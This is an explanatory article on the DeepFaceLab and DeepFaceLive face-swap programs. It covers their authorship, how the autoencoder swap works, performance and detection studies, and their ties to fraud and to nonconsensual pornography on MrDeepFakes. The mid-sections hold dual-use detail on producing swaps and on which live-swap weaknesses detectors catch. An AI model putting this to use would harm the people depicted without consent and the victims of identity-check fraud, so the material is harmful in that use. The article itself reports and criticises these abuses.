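# DeepFaceLab and DeepFaceLive: two open-source face-swap programs and their uses

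## What is DeepFaceLab, and how does it swap a face?

DeepFaceLab is a free program that replaces one person's face in a video with another person's. A developer known as iperov published it in 2018 on GitHub, the largest host of open-source code. It runs on a home computer with a good graphics card. People have used it for satire, advertisements and film effects, and for a great deal of pornography showing real people without their consent. The same developer later wrote DeepFaceLive, which swaps faces during a live stream or video call.

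DeepFaceLab makes deepfakes, which are videos, images or recordings in which a neural network has altered or generated a person's likeness. A face swap is a deepfake that keeps the original pose and expression and changes only whose face it is. The source is the person whose face goes in, and the destination is the video that receives it. The two terms are easy to mix up, and the program's own authors have done so in print.

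### Origins and authorship

Deepfakes first appeared in 2017 on Reddit, where a user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic face swaps. Volunteers soon posted code based on that user's thread to GitHub, under an account that had the same name but belonged to other people. That December, the maintainers wrote in *faceswap-playground* (2017), a companion page for newcomers, that the project was "not yet ready to use for non technical people". The code grew into a separate open-source program, Faceswap.

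DeepFaceLab followed half a year later. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates its repository (the project's folder of code) to 4 June 2018, names iperov as the owner and lists a licence that lets anyone copy and modify the code. The program built on earlier work. An early README, the page shown to visitors to the repository, describes its smallest model as the one in Faceswap and in FakeApp, an early desktop program, but with a new error measure and better masking. An older README, which survives in a fork (another user's copy of the repository), dismissively lists Faceswap as "Something that was before DeepFaceLab and still remains in the past".

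The fullest technical account is *DeepFaceLab* (2020), a paper iperov wrote with academic researchers and other developers. They posted it in May 2020 and last revised it in June 2021. In the paper, they call the program "the current dominant deepfake framework for face-swapping". A smaller group of six authors published a journal version, *Deepfacelab* (Liu, Perov and colleagues, 2023), in *Pattern Recognition*.

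Motherboard, the technology desk of Vice, identified DeepFaceLab's main developer in 2022 as a Russian man who goes by the name Ivan Perov, in *It Takes 2 Clicks to Get From ‘Deep Tom Cruise’ to Vile Deepfake Porn*. Kunlin Liu, the doctoral candidate who submitted the DeepFaceLab paper, told its reporters that Perov was "the main guy who construct the whole framework". Some published accounts of who made the program are wrong. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) states that DeepFaceLab's creators also built MrDeepFakes, a site for pornographic deepfakes. Others claim that the site's operator created the program. Neither claim fits Motherboard's reporting.

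The confusion is understandable because the preprint server's author list for the paper included "Mr. Dpfks", the name that the operator of MrDeepFakes used on the site. The paper's final version does not list that name. Liu told Vice that he had taken it out but forgotten to update the server's list. He said the operator had contributed to the project by running a huge forum about the program, but had not contributed to the paper. DeepFaceLab's page sent users to that forum for its main guide, and Perov posted there, so the two projects were close, but hosting the guide did not make the operator an author of the software.

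It is less clear who wrote which parts of the code. Liu said that the researchers passed their methods to Nikolay Chervoniy, who ran an offshoot of DeepFaceLab on computers rented from Google, and that Chervoniy added them through Perov's account. Chervoniy denied this. The paper spells the main developer's name both "Perov" and "Petrov", while the journal version uses "Perov".

### Extraction

The *DeepFaceLab* paper divides face swapping into extraction, training and conversion. Extraction turns two sets of video into two facesets, each a collection of aligned pictures of one person's face.

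A detector first finds the faces in each frame and draws a box around each one. A second network then marks landmarks on every face, such as the corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and points along the jaw. In a video, small landmark errors that differ from one frame to the next make the finished face tremble.

The program then uses the landmarks to bring every face to a standard position. It takes a template with the eyes, nose and mouth in fixed places and looks for the similarity transform that best carries the landmarks onto it. A similarity transform can shift, rotate and resize a picture, but it cannot stretch or bend it. If p is a landmark in the frame and q is the matching point of the template, the program chooses a scale s, a rotation R and a shift t so that

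q ≈ sRp + t

with the smallest total squared error over all the landmarks. The face keeps its proportions, so a narrow face stays narrow. The program can also run the transform backwards, which is how the new face later finds its way back into the frame.

The last step of extraction makes a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the face. Without it, the model would train on hair, glasses or a hand across the mouth as if they were skin. General-purpose segmentation networks can make these masks but fail on some shots, so DeepFaceLab includes XSeg, a masking network that users train themselves. They outline the face in a few pictures, and XSeg learns to outline it in the rest of that faceset.

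### Training: one encoder and two decoders

A face-swap model can't be trained on examples of the correct result, because no photograph exists of the source making exactly the destination's expression, at the same angle and in the same light. DeepFaceLab avoids this problem by using an autoencoder, a network with two parts. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, called the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it.

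The simpler of the program's two designs is called DF. Both people share an encoder, E, and an intermediate layer, I, that condenses the encoder's output further. Each person has a separate decoder: S for the source and D for the destination. Given a source face x and a destination face y, training pushes the network towards

S(I(E(x))) ≈ x

D(I(E(y))) ≈ y

So the network never practises a swap at all. It only practises rebuilding each person from that person's own pictures. During most of training it receives slightly warped copies of the faces and has to restore the unwarped originals, which makes plain copying a poor strategy. To swap, the program encodes a destination face and hands the code to the source's decoder:

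swapped face = S(I(E(y)))

The developers of Faceswap, whose original model has the same layout, explain that this works because the narrow middle of the network should let only some information through. It should pass on that a person is looking to the right, because either decoder needs to know that, but not that the person's eyes are blue, because the decoder for that face has already learned their colour. If too much gets through, the decoder redraws the input picture and no swap happens. Their guide also describes the opposite mistake, in which the two people share every part of the network. Such a network becomes good at rebuilding both faces but can never exchange them.

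Training encourages this separation, but the design doesn't guarantee it. The source's decoder has only been trained to reconstruct images of the source, so it has to extrapolate when an expression, angle or kind of light is missing from that faceset.

### LIAE: carrying over light and face shape

Lighting is where DF falls short by the account of the *DeepFaceLab* paper: the swapped face inherits too little of the destination's light. The second design, LIAE, deals with this by moving the split between the two people. Encoder and decoder are now both shared, and what differs is the middle. One intermediate layer, AB, processes both people. Another, B, processes only the destination. The decoder, here G, always receives two codes side by side:

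source: G[AB(E(x)), AB(E(x))] ≈ x

destination: G[B(E(y)), AB(E(y))] ≈ y

The source has no layer of its own, so its AB code fills both places. The decoder learns in this way that a doubled AB code calls for the source's face, while a B code next to an AB code calls for the destination's. For the swap, the program leaves out B and doubles the AB code of a destination face:

swapped face = G[AB(E(y)), AB(E(y))]

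This helps with lighting because both AB and the decoder were trained on the destination's frames. The code can represent the scene's lighting and the decoder has learned to render it, whereas DF's source decoder was never trained to render that scene. Face shape can carry over in the same way. According to the early DeepFaceLab README, LIAE can partly correct for differences in face shape, but the result is harder to recognise as the source. DF leaves the face unmorphed and suits people whose faces are already alike.

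LIAE also swaps well in one direction and badly in the other, according to Faceswap's guide. A trained DF model can swap in both directions because each person has a decoder. In LIAE, the B layer has never processed a source face, so it cannot produce a useful result for the reverse swap. LIAE does use less graphics memory than an older design, IAE, which had one layer for each person and a third that they shared.

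Both designs are older than the paper. The README credits DF to a developer called dfaker. It says LIAE stands for "Less agressive [sic] Improved Autoencoder" and came from combining DF with IAE and experimenting. The paper organised and explained the work of a hobbyist community at least as much as it introduced anything new.

### What the network tries to minimise

Training needs a number that measures how far a rebuilt face is from the original. By default DeepFaceLab adds two such numbers together. Mean squared error, MSE, subtracts the pictures pixel by pixel, squares the differences and averages them. DSSIM, or structural dissimilarity, compares small patches of the pictures by their average brightness, their contrast and the way their light and dark areas vary together. It derives from a similarity score, SSIM, that equals 1 for identical patches:

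DSSIM = (1 − SSIM) / 2

According to the *DeepFaceLab* paper, DSSIM helps the network learn a general human face sooner, and MSE gives better clarity. DSSIM gives a low error to an eye with the right structure, even if its shade is off, while MSE penalizes any difference in a pixel's value. The decoder also predicts a mask along with the face, and another error term trains the mask.

DeepFaceLab can swap faces without a generative adversarial network (GAN), although Ding and Suresh call it a GAN-based model. In a GAN, one network generates pictures and is trained to make a second network classify them as real. DeepFaceLab can add such a second network to sharpen fine detail, but this option is off by default.

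### Conversion

After training, the program goes through the destination video frame by frame. It aligns the face, produces the swapped version and runs the similarity transform backwards to put the new face where the old one was. With F for the repositioned face, T for the original frame and M for the mask (1 inside the face, 0 outside, and something between at a soft edge), the simplest combination is

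output = M × F + (1 − M) × T

for every pixel. Done this crudely the join usually shows, because the two people have different skin and sat under different lamps. DeepFaceLab offers several methods of colour transfer. One of the oldest, Reinhard's, shifts the colours of the new face until their average and spread match those of the face it replaces. Poisson blending goes further. It keeps the changes from pixel to pixel inside the new face, which carry the features, and recalculates the absolute values so that they meet the surrounding skin at the boundary. Finally, a separate network trained to add detail to faces sharpens the result, which would otherwise look soft beside the rest of the frame.

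The *DeepFaceLab* paper's text on source-to-destination conversion, which describes this phase, mixes up which decoder supplies the face and which person's image receives it. The figures are clear and match what the program does. The encoder takes in a destination face, the source's decoder (or LIAE's doubled code) draws it as the source, and the program puts the result back into the destination frame.

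### How well it works

The DeepFaceLab paper compares the program with two earlier methods on 100 frames from each of 500 videos in FaceForensics++, a public collection for research on manipulated faces. The test used a small model that produces faces 96 pixels wide, trained for about three hours on one GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card from 2017.

DeepFaceLab matched the original head pose, meaning the direction the head points, much more closely than the other two methods did. Its average error was 1.12, against 4.75 and 6.01. It did worse than the method by Yuval Nirkin and colleagues on landmarks, which record the positions of the lips, eyelids and brows and are the closest thing in the test to a measure of expression. DeepFaceLab's landmark error was 0.73, more than twice the other method's 0.35. The DeepFaceLab paper nevertheless claims that the program preserves expression better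 than both rivals, which the landmark errors contradict.

The test also provides little evidence about the "cinema-quality" results claimed in the abstract. The program can produce faces up to 640 pixels wide, and the makers of its best-known videos train their models for far longer than three hours. A short run at 96 pixels is a reasonable way to compare the methods, but it measures the program well below its best.

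*Practical Digital Disguises* (Wilson, Shic and colleagues, 2022) describes a more informative trial, run by people with no stake in the software. They wanted to share recordings of autism assessments without revealing who the children were. Blurring the faces would also have hidden the gaze and expressions that clinicians need to see. The team had recordings of 22 sessions of about an hour each, with children aged 5 to 16, filmed from a corner of the room. The faces were small, and some of the children spun in their chairs or ran about.

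Extraction was the first problem. In the four sessions reported individually, automatic detection found the child's face in 54% to 95% of the frames where it should have. The researchers built a tool for marking the missed faces by hand, which took 20 to 60 minutes per session and raised the range to 87–98%. For the swap, they chose a DF-type model with 128-pixel faces. They pretrained it for 100,000 iterations, or rounds of adjustment, on 100,000 face images of six people from their recordings. For each session, they then trained a copy for another 100,000 iterations on that session's child and the replacement face.

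Wilson and colleagues tested whether the children could still be recognized by running three face-recognition systems on the frames, with five reference pictures of each of the 22 children. The table gives the share of frames in which the right child was the closest match, and the share in which the right child was among the ten closest.

| Recognition system | Closest match, original | Closest match, swapped | Ten closest, original | Ten closest, swapped |
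|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facenet | 39% | 16% | 78% | 75% |
| DeepFace | 69% | 28% | 93% | 87% |
| ArcFace | 63% | 19% | 78% | 74% |

The swap cut correct first guesses by more than half, but they stayed above the chance level of about 5%. It hardly changed how often the correct match was among the ten closest. The authors suspect this is partly because the pool of children was small, and accuracy on swapped faces fell when they added more people. With heavy blurring instead of a swap, the systems made almost no correct matches.

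The swap preserved expressions poorly. An automatic classifier gave the swapped face the same expression as the original in only 41% of frames. Happy faces mostly stayed happy (71%), but of about 36,000 frames labelled sad before the swap, slightly more were labelled happy afterwards than sad. Gaze was preserved better. When the software could read a gaze direction in the swapped face, it matched the original 69% of the time, in a test with nine possible directions. The software could read a direction more often after the swap than before. The researchers think the network may have been filling in an average gaze where the child's eyes were hidden, which would be a problem in an autism assessment.

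The classifiers make mistakes, and small, moving faces are close to the hardest material to work with, so these figures don't represent what a patient user can get from good footage. But like the landmark result in the paper, they suggest that DeepFaceLab is better at putting a convincing face at the right angle than at reproducing what the original face was doing.

### The price of a model for each pair

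The process described so far needs a network trained for two particular people, which takes a lot of computing time. The 22 clinical sessions required 2.2 million training iterations on top of the pretraining. According to the early DeepFaceLab README, even the smallest model, whose faces were 64 pixels wide, took two days to train on an Intel processor of the period without a graphics card. Faceswap's developers estimate that doubling the resolution takes four times the memory and four times as long. The process also takes human labour. "Unfortunately, there is no 'make everything ok' button in DeepFaceLab," iperov wrote in the README, which also recommends some skill with professional video-editing software.

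Newer methods need only one photograph of the source. Their developers train a single network in advance on many people. The network reduces the photograph to a description of the person's identity and redraws the destination face to match, with no further training for the pair. The older DeepFaceLab README links to one such method, SimSwap. Liu and colleagues argue against this approach in the journal version of their paper because, however the model is refined, all its information about the source's identity comes from one image. A single picture shows one expression from one angle, whereas a faceset can show the same person laughing or in profile. The page for DeepFaceLive, iperov's later program, offers swaps from a single photo and directs anyone who wants higher quality or a closer match to train a model in DeepFaceLab.

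The quicker result is good enough for many purposes, including pornography made without consent. Ding and Suresh count around 200 services that turn an uploaded photograph of a person into a synthetic nude within minutes, for customers with no technical skill. Unlike face-swap programs, these nudify apps keep the person's face and invent a body. The customer needs only the photograph, whereas DeepFaceLab requires two facesets, a capable graphics card and days of work. The resulting pictures are often recognisably fake, but Ding and Suresh argue that they still harm the people in them.

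## What does DeepFaceLive add, and how has it been used in streaming and scams?

Training is the slow part of making a deepfake with DeepFaceLab. DeepFaceLive uses a face model that someone has already trained, so the user can load it, sit in front of a webcam and appear on a stream or video call with that face. The source is the person in the model, and the destination is the user's webcam video. According to The Daily Dot, iperov showed the interface on a deepfake forum in late April 2021. He released the code on GitHub later that year.

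### Three modes

The main mode uses face models trained in DeepFaceLab. DeepFaceLive's page lists 30 ready-made ones, and iperov invited users to contribute more. He wrote there that the people in them "do not exists", apart from Keanu Reeves, and that any similarity to real people was accidental. This is false, because the list also includes Jackie Chan and the Chinese actress Dilraba Dilmurat, and names like "Silwan Stillwone" are obvious alterations of real ones, in this case Sylvester Stallone's.

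A second mode needs only one photograph of the source. Going by DeepFaceLive's change history, iperov added it around 2023, so the program's first users could not swap in a stranger's face from a single photograph.

The third mode, Face Animator, makes a still picture of someone move to match the user's face or a video, so it isn't a face swap in the usual sense. iperov wrote that "the quality is not the best", that every pair of faces needs its own tuning, and that the results were good enough for funny videos and memes.

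### Forty milliseconds per frame

Training takes many thousands of rounds, but a trained network needs only one pass to swap a face. For a DF model, that pass is the calculation S(I(E(y))) from the previous section. A gaming graphics card can do it fast enough for video.

How fast is fast enough? At 25 frames a second, a new frame arrives every

1000 ms / 25 = 40 ms

and the program has to find the face, align it, draw the new one and blend it in. If it handles one frame at a time, all four steps together must fit into 40 milliseconds. If it works on several frames at once, like an assembly line, each step can take up to 40 milliseconds, but the finished picture comes out later. The guide to using DeepFaceLive in video calls warns of a delay.

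iperov gives the figure of 25 frames a second only for Face Animator, on a graphics card rated at 35 TFLOPS, or 35 trillion calculations a second. Such a card can do at most 35 trillion × 0.04 = 1.4 trillion calculations per frame. That is roughly the rating of an RTX 3090, a top gaming card from 2020. DeepFaceLive's page recommends an RTX 2070 or better for the program as a whole, and an RTX 2070 has about a fifth of that speed, so 35 TFLOPS is not a requirement for ordinary swaps.

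The deadline also rules out most of the extra work that goes into a good recorded deepfake. A DeepFaceLab user can correct a mask, mark a face that the detector missed or train the model for another week, while a live call allows only one attempt at each frame.

### Hands and mismatched faces

Early live swaps had visible faults. *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (2022) counts DeepFaceLive among the newest live face-swap tools and reports a fault that viewers would probably miss. The researchers showed a pattern on the caller's screen and looked for its reflection in the eyes. A real cornea reflects the pattern, but the live deepfakes they tested could not reproduce it.

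A hand in front of the face is a more obvious problem, because the program has to keep the hand and redraw only the face behind it. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested how much this still matters. Six volunteers recorded 108 live sessions: 36 with their own faces, 36 with DeepFaceLive and 36 with FaceFusion, a newer open-source program that works from reference photos. The volunteers first held still and then performed random tasks, while a detector that had not been trained on either program's output scored the video.

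The table shows how well the detector separated swapped faces from real ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real recording. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

| Task | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Changing expression | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.93 | 0.94 |
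| Covering part of the face with a hand | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Two tasks at once | 0.93 | 0.87 |

With FaceFusion, a hand over the face made the fake harder to detect than holding still did. This is probably because the researchers had turned on a mask that keeps foreground objects in front of the new face, but they ran no sessions without it. For DeepFaceLive, the differences between tasks could be due to chance, since there were only six volunteers. Across both programs, averaging the scores over all the tasks improved detection, raising the AUC from 0.878 when the volunteers held still to 0.988.

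People also took longer to complete tasks with DeepFaceLive, partly because of the processing delay. The median time per task was 4.0 seconds, compared with 3.1 seconds with a real face. The complete checking system missed two of the 72 fake sessions and rejected four of the 36 real ones.

Firc and colleagues gave each volunteer faces of the same gender and ethnic group, because a mismatch in either most reliably breaks a swap. But a scam only has to convince one person, who may be looking at a phone. In a passage quoted in Belshaw's *Real-time deepfake videos for fun and exploitation*, WIRED reported that some of the fakes used by Nigerian romance scammers were obvious, but that a small screen and an unstable connection can hide the flaws.

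### Streaming and entertainment

In the best-known early demonstration, a TikTok user in Russia appeared as Arnold Schwarzenegger to strangers on a random video chat service, the Daily Dot reported. The evidence for early use on Twitch, the main live-streaming site, is weaker. It comes from a Russian YouTuber, Vladislav Pedro, who said streamers had already started using the program there, Tran reports in *New Deepfake Tool Turns Livestreamers Into Someone Else in Real Time*. In the same article, the deepfake researcher Henry Ajder warned that adult performers might wear celebrities' faces without consent and that others would try to fool facial recognition.

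By 2026 there was an app made for streamers, called Delulu. 404 Media's *Streamer Realtime Deepfakes Himself into Mr. Beast* describes the British streamer Sam Pepper using it on Kick, a rival to Twitch with looser rules. He made himself look like the YouTuber MrBeast and spoke as if confessing to child abuse.

### Frauds linked to DeepFaceLive by name

Little evidence ties DeepFaceLive to fraud. Most of it comes from a security company and a news investigation, and neither connects the program to a particular victim or loss.

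Analysts at iProov, a company that sells identity checks, found that SwapFace, DeepFaceLive and Swapstream were the most common tools in attacks on remote identity checks, according to SC Magazine's *Deepfake face swap attacks on ID verification systems up 704% in 2023*. In a remote check, a bank, for example, asks a new customer to show their face on camera. The 704% in the headline is the rise in face-swap attacks between the first and second halves of 2023, according to iProov's *704% increase in face swap attacks reported as use of deepfakes skyrockets* (2024). That figure is hard to interpret without the number of attacks behind it or DeepFaceLive's share of them, and iProov benefits when its customers worry about deepfakes.

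For the 2025 news investigation *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here*, a 404 Media reporter spent months watching Telegram channels where fraudsters trade methods. The article describes three live face-swap set-ups. Two rely on apps called Amigo AI and Magicam. The third uses DeepFaceLive or a newer program, Deep-Live-Cam, and needs a more powerful laptop. This is good evidence that fraudsters know about DeepFaceLive, but it doesn't show how many use it.

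Detection researchers also use the program. One team made 1,500 test videos with it for *Shaking the Fake* (2024), which describes it as a widely used face-swap application. That description is some evidence of the program's popularity, but not of its use in crime.

### Live swaps made with unknown software

Police did not name the program used in the following cases. The clearest is a romance scam in Hong Kong, where police arrested 27 people in October 2024 and put the losses at $46 million. The scammers began with generated photos of attractive women and used live deepfakes when victims asked for video calls, according to Dark Reading's *Hong Kong Crime Ring Swindles Victims Out of $46M* (2024).

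404 Media's reporter also saw videos in which a second camera films the scammer at work. In one, a young Black man at a laptop appears on Skype as an older white man and flatters an elderly woman. The swap is plainly live, but it's unclear from the video which program produced it.

Scam compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos have since advertised jobs for "AI models", people who handle about a hundred live video calls a day, according to Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026). WIRED's *The Ultra-Realistic AI Face Swapping Platform Driving Romance Scams* (2025) reports that United Nations officials have identified more than ten face-swap tools that criminals in the region may be using.

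In two other cases, police reported a face swap but gave less detail about how it worked. Yicai Global's *China Uncovers Country's Largest AI Face Swap Scam for Nearly USD610,000* (2023) reports that a man in Fuzhou, China, transferred 4.3 million yuan (about $610,000) in April 2023 after a WeChat video call from someone with a friend's face and voice. In August 2023, Hong Kong police arrested nine people suspected of using stolen identities and a face-swap program to apply for online loans. The sum involved was HK$200,000 (about $26,000), according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator from June 2024.

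Live face swaps can fool identity checks. David Maimon, a fraud researcher at the company SentiLink, showed 404 Media a video of a deepfake passing the check on the payment service Cash App. But a prominent teacher of these scams, who calls himself Format Boy, told the reporter that the technology worked for romance scams but was "not quite yet" good enough for identity checks. Both may be right, since checks differ and a swap that passes once may not pass reliably.

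### The Arup case and other recorded video

The most famous deepfake fraud probably involved no live face swap. In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong joined a video conference with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues, then authorised transfers of about HK$200 million ($25 million). The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* reported that Arup, an engineering firm, later confirmed it was the victim.

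According to the Hong Kong government, police believe that the fraudsters in the Arup case made the whole conference in advance from public video and voice recordings, and there was no interaction between them and the employee. They gave their instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and carried on by text message. Police have not said what software the fraudsters used. So the case is not evidence about DeepFaceLive or live face swaps, although writers often cite it as an example of live deepfakes. Firc and colleagues, for example, mention it in the introduction to their study of live face swaps.

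A second Hong Kong case, from May 2024, looks similar. An employee of a trading company spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a fake finance chief and transferred almost HK$4 million. Police believe the fraudster altered public videos and played them during the meeting.

Some video-call scams show a familiar face using real recordings instead of deepfakes. *Don't Trust a Familiar Face in a Video Call Scam* (David, 2026) describes an FBI alert from November 2026 about North Korean hackers who play secretly recorded webcam clips of earlier victims. The hackers claim that the target's audio is broken and offer a "fix" that installs malware. The FBI estimates that they stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months.

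*Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million. These totals also cover cloned voices and fake celebrity endorsements, so they don't show how much of the fraud involved face-swapping.

### What has replaced it

iperov first archived the DeepFaceLive repository, which made it read-only, in November 2023. Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to the code to November 2024 and lists the repository as archived. People can still run the copies they have, but newer programs ask less of them.

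Deep-Live-Cam, the closest successor to DeepFaceLive, is a free, open-source program that swaps faces live. It needs only one photograph, so users don't have to find or train a face model first. King of Computer Media's *Watch out for video scams!* (2026) warned in June that it "lets anyone impersonate anyone". DeepFaceLive also had a single-photo mode by then.

Fraudsters can also pay for a product with technical support. Haotian AI, a Chinese-language service, advertises up to 50 settings, including cheekbone size and eye position, for adjusting a face that doesn't fit. WIRED reported that the service's Telegram channel had more than 20,000 subscribers. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, found at least $3.9 million in payments to wallets linked to the service, and almost half of the payments had ties to a scam marketplace under US sanctions. After WIRED contacted Telegram, the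 main channel became inaccessible.

For 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*, a reporter obtained a copy of Haotian and watched a colleague use it to appear with the reporter's face on a Microsoft Teams call. 404 Media reported that the fake face remained convincing when the colleague pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin. This suggests that putting a hand in front of the face no longer reliably exposes the best commercial face-swap software.

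Nobody has published market shares for these tools, so how far DeepFaceLive's use has fallen is unknown. 404 Media found that fraudsters seem to switch whenever a cheaper tool offers good quality, and iProov's *Threat Intelligence One-Pager* for 2025 counts 127 face-swap tools.

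## Did DeepFaceLab make most deepfakes, and most deepfake pornography?

DeepFaceLab was probably the leading program for making deepfake videos in the early 2020s, including pornographic ones, but nobody has measured its share. The best-known figure comes from the project's own page, and no published count supports it. Much of the production of sexual deepfakes has moved to other tools since the early 2020s.

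### The 95% and 96% figures

In the DeepFaceLab README of September 2021, iperov claimed, "More than 95% of deepfake videos are created with DeepFaceLab." He gave no source or method, and he didn't define a deepfake video. Checking the claim would require a representative sample of deepfake videos and a way to tell which program made each one. Viewers usually can't tell from the finished video. Motherboard could not verify the figure in its 2022 investigation, but stated as fact in the same article that most deepfakes were made with DeepFaceLab. The line is missing from the final README, in place when iperov archived the repository in November 2024.

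A similar percentage from 2019 describes the content of deepfake videos, not the software used to make them. Henry Ajder, the deepfake researcher quoted earlier on live face swaps, co-wrote a report that found that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic.

If the two figures were both right and described the same videos, DeepFaceLab's share of the pornography would be between about 95% and 99%. Out of every 100 videos, 96 would be pornographic and 5 would come from other programs. If all 5 were pornographic, 91 of the 96 pornographic videos would have been made with DeepFaceLab. If only one was, 95 of the 96 would have been.

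The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on weak figures. The 96% dates from 2019, and the 95% comes from a page published two years later that cites no count. If nearly all deepfake videos are pornographic, DeepFaceLab's share of the pornography must be close to its share of all deepfake videos. For example, if it was used for 60% of all deepfake videos, it was used for between 58% and 63% of the pornographic ones. Both questions in the heading therefore depend on DeepFaceLab's overall share, which has not been measured.

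### Credits, tutorials and forum posts

There is better evidence that DeepFaceLab was dominant, but none of it gives a percentage. Motherboard found that most makers of nonconsensual deepfake pornography credited the program. Almost all the high-quality videos that went viral and led to commercial work were made with it. But creators choose whether to credit their software, and viral videos aren't typical deepfakes.

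Beginners were likely to come across it too. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta et al., 2023) examined 30 YouTube videos from a search for "deepfake tutorial". Of these, 56.7% linked directly to DeepFaceLab or DeepFaceLive. Videos that linked to or mentioned the two programs had 86.6% of the views. The sample is small, and YouTube's search results vary by user.

The most detailed evidence comes from MrDeepFakes, the pornographic site whose forum hosted DeepFaceLab's main guide. For *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), Han, Li and colleagues collected the site's public pages in October and November 2023. They recorded 43,350 forum posts and the details of 42,986 videos, which had more than 1.5 billion views in total. They report that creators made most of the videos with DeepFaceLab or Faceswap, an older open-source program.

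The paper gives no separate share for DeepFaceLab and doesn't explain how the researchers arrived at "most". They downloaded no videos, and the details they list for each one, such as title, description and uploader, don't include the software used to make it. The statement is probably based on posts in the forum.

The forum did favour DeepFaceLab heavily. The main DeepFaceLab guide had 2 million views, the most of any guide, and members linked to the program's repository 203 times. They preferred it because it coped better with objects in front of a face, ran on weaker computers and had a developer who didn't object to pornography. One member complained that Faceswap's team wouldn't acknowledge such uses at all. DeepFaceLab alone therefore probably made most of the videos on the site. This is an inference about only one site, although MrDeepFakes was the largest of its kind.

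### What people did on MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes, a video site with a discussion forum, opened in February 2018, eight days after Reddit removed the forum where deepfakes began. Timmerman and colleagues collected more than 5,200 of the MrDeepFakes forum's threads, from its opening to August 2021. The largest group, 42%, dealt with technical matters such as software errors and training. In another 742 threads, members asked others to make a deepfake, and 98.5% of these requests were for pornography.

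Many requests came with an offer of money. There were 70 new threads in the paid section in August 2021, compared with about seven paid requests a month on the old Reddit forum. Han and colleagues later found 830 paid requests and read a random sample of 263. Few gave a price. Prices in the 58 posts across the paid section that gave one ranged from $1 to $1,500, and sellers asked for $87.50 on average. Moderators warned buyers that work priced under about $50 would be poor.

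In nearly a quarter of the sampled requests, buyers explicitly mentioned their own sexual pleasure. Some wanted to humiliate the woman they named. Others presented the video as a contribution to the community (7% of requests), and a few called it art.

The site claimed to allow only videos of celebrities, whom it defined partly by follower counts, such as 100,000 on Instagram. Han and colleagues checked the 1,942 people who appeared most often, 95.3% of whom were women. They found that 271 of these people (14%) fell far short of the site's thresholds, and 29 had no online presence the researchers could find. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters with little or no following. One buyer asked for a video of his partner and later thanked the seller for it.

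The forum's collections of faces, called facesets, are not reliable evidence of who appeared in the pornography. Timmerman and colleagues counted 455 people in its celebrity faceset section, almost a third of them men. Some members made non-pornographic film parodies, and the same facesets work for those.

### How the project and the site depended on each other

Timmerman and colleagues counted eight links to MrDeepFakes in DeepFaceLab's README. These included links to the main guide, celebrity facesets, pretrained models and discussion of the software. Such resources saved users a great deal of work, since the forum's moderators recommended 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of a face for a realistic result. The README also called the site "the biggest NSFW English community".

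The site depended just as much on the program, because without free software that the forum's members could teach each other to use, it would have had far fewer videos. Half the threads in the forum's sections on sexual deepfake videos were about troubleshooting, according to Han and colleagues. About four in five threads in the question sections got an answer, typically within a few hours.

Some of the same people worked on both DeepFaceLab and the site. Han and colleagues found an account with a "Developer" badge that appeared to belong to DeepFaceLab's maintainer. The 2020 preprint's author list included the site's operator and several other people who seemed to be active members, including staff and administrators. Motherboard reported that Perov had shared a faceset of a celebrity who was a minor at the time and was off limits under the site's own rules. It also saw chats in which Nikolay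 Chervoniy helped users who were clearly making nonconsensual pornography.

Timmerman and colleagues put part of the blame on other platforms' bans. Reddit had removed technical help along with pornography, and both reappeared on MrDeepFakes. Members came to expect that any other forum would be shut down too, so people who wanted to learn visual effects ended up on a pornographic site. This largely explains why users went there, but it doesn't excuse the developers, who already had their own Discord and Telegram groups and could have posted the guide elsewhere.

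Perov declined to comment to Motherboard. Chervoniy denied any affiliation with pornography and said, "How people use that tool is not our responsibility." He said the project still relied on the site because its guide was the most complete and had taken years to put together. That is a practical reason for the links, but it weakens his denial, because the developers were directing newcomers to a place where most of the demand was for pornography of people who hadn't agreed to it.

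In both versions of the academic paper on DeepFaceLab, the authors name visual-effects artists as the program's most common users. They concede that deepfakes can violate people's rights over their own image, but argue that withholding the paper wouldn't have stopped the technology. Han and colleagues note that neither version directly discusses sexual deepfakes.

### Film, television and advertising

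The program's most famous results are not pornographic. In 2021 the visual-effects artist Chris Umé used it to make "DeepTomCruise", a series of TikTok videos with a fake Tom Cruise that quickly passed 100 million views. Disney hired a YouTuber called Shamook after he put Mark Hamill's face into a scene from *The Mandalorian*. A group now known as Deep Voodoo worked on *Sassy Justice*, a web series by the makers of *South Park*, and on Kendrick Lamar's music video for "The Heart Part 5". Motherboard linked all of this work to DeepFaceLab.

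Some of this professional use was lucrative. Umé co-founded a company, Metaphysic, which raised $7.5 million and worked for clients such as Gillette. The company's advertisement for the Belgian Football Association used DeepFaceLab. Nobody has counted the commercial videos, but there would have to be a great many to approach the 42,986 videos on MrDeepFakes.

Motherboard complained that Umé linked to DeepFaceLab under his videos and DeepFaceLab linked to MrDeepFakes, so his viewers were two clicks away from the pornography. Metaphysic's chief executive, Thomas Graham, replied that crediting software makers was the ethical thing to do and was not an endorsement. He said the company now used mostly its own tools and had largely moved away from DeepFaceLab, although Umé had credited the program in a video as recently as that January.

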